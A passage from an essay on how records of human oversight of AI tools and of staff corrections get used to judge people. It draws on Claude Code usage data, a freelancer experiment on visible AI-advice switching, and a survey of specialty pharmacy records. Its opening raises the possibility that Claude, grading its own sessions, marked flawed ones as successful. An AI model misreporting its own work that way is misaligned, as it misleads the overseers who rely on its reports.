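The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved. But Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so it could have marked sessions as successful despite errors that neither it nor the staff noticed. The count would also have fallen if staff had learned to give better instructions at the start.

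Anthropic also studied how Claude Code users in general change with experience. Newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They would seem careless to a manager who looked only at approvals and stricter to one who looked only at interruptions.

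Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings make new users approve each action. Automatic approval may also come from what Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls "approval fatigue", when all approvals start to feel the same whatever they are for.

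Not every interruption was a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. A bonus for fewer interruptions would therefore penalise people for stopping a frozen agent and give them a reason to let errors through.

### How people behave when someone is watching

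Even without a bonus, people may change their decisions because someone will see them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch to it. Afterwards, a personnel specialist would rate them, and the best-rated could return at double the pay. One group knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while another knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

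Workers whose switching was visible took the AI system's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Keeping their own answers more often would look like independent judgement in a log of overrides, but their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they were likely to be next time. Telling them that the specialist also knew about their good record made no difference. They seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgement, and their fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some workers to rate others, the raters penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on the other person's accuracy.

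These were short jobs for an unfamiliar employer, and a company that praises staff for using AI might get the opposite result. The bail judges also followed more of the AI system's advice to jail people just before an election. In both cases, people may have chosen the decision that would be easier to defend.

People may also respond differently when a program assesses their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants who expected an AI system to assess their writing used outside help twice as often as those who expected a person. The researchers inferred outside help from pasted text, so the figure is approximate.

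### What specialty pharmacies record

The purpose of a record also affects what people put in it. *Capturing Value* (Zuckerman, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2023 survey of 24 American specialty pharmacies, which belong to hospital systems and manage complex or expensive medicines. The survey asked why the pharmacies recorded pharmacists' interventions and what they wrote down.

| Reason for recording | Pharmacies | What they recorded | Pharmacies |
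|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | 23 | Time spent | 14 |
| Internal quality checks | 21 | Harm that might have followed | 10 |
| Research | 12 | Cost that might have followed | 4 |
| Contracts | 7 | Probability of the harm | 2 |
| Dividing up costs | 2 | Whether it would have happened without the pharmacist | 0 |

An accrediting body mainly wants evidence that pharmacists find problems and act on them, and a short note of each intervention provides that. Estimating what the pharmacists achieved requires the last two items in the table, which almost nobody recorded. Zuckerman and colleagues also think the focus on accreditation may explain why those items are missing. The survey can't prove this, since busy pharmacists may leave out a probability because it is hard to judge. The 24 pharmacies volunteered to answer, so they may keep better records than most.

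The pharmacies also differed in what they counted. Most counted a change of dose, but they were less likely to count correcting an error after the medicine had gone out or helping a patient get it paid for. Only six sorted their data by the team or person who intervened. If a hospital used a log like this to rank its pharmacists, one who spent her week helping patients get their medicines paid for could come last.

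None of the pharmacies shared the data with patients, although 18 shared it with their staff.

### Records that people can trust

Records that name the people who made corrections let an organisation recognise work that would otherwise go unnoticed when the result is good, and they give those people evidence when they ask for a raise. People also need to see their own results to learn from them. The evidence against using such records to judge people is strongest for correction counts and for scores based on a few cases. I think an organisation should keep the names but restrict who can see them, and should not tie pay to the number of corrections.

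One way to do this is to separate learning from appraisal. The pharmacist and a senior colleague who coaches her would see her individual results, but her manager would not. The manager should have no access to the file, because a promise not to look is probably too weak. Almog's workers changed their behaviour even though they knew that the specialist was supposed to consider only accuracy. The hospital would need an exception, defined in advance, for serious danger to patients. If the exception is vague, staff will treat every entry as part of their appraisal. To appraise her, the hospital can have independent experts judge a separate sample of her decisions.

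Managers can use team results instead. If ten pharmacists make 20 overrides each and 130 of the 200 are good, the 95% interval for the share of good overrides is 58% to 71%. This is much narrower than the interval for one person, and narrow enough to notice a large change from one year to the next. A team figure can hide one person who needs help, which is another reason to keep the private record. It also gives little privacy in a team of two or three, because everyone can guess whose mistakes lowered the score.

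Staff should also be able to contest entries. Suppose the log shows that the pharmacist approved a dangerous dose, but the new kidney result appeared on her screen only after she had signed. She should be able to add this, and someone other than her manager should decide whether to change the finding. The hospital should keep the original entry beside her reply so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Staff should also be able to report missing entries, such as an engineer's warning that appears only in a conversation with an agent, and to contest experts' opinions as well as facts.

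Some disputes are easier to settle if the record also states how much authority the person had. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend making clear who may override the AI system and which of its recommendations are compulsory. They also suggest safe ways to report near misses. Holstein and colleagues want workers to have a say in how employers design incentives. For example, before a bonus scheme starts, pharmacists could point out that it would pay them more for changing a safe dose than for teaching a colleague.
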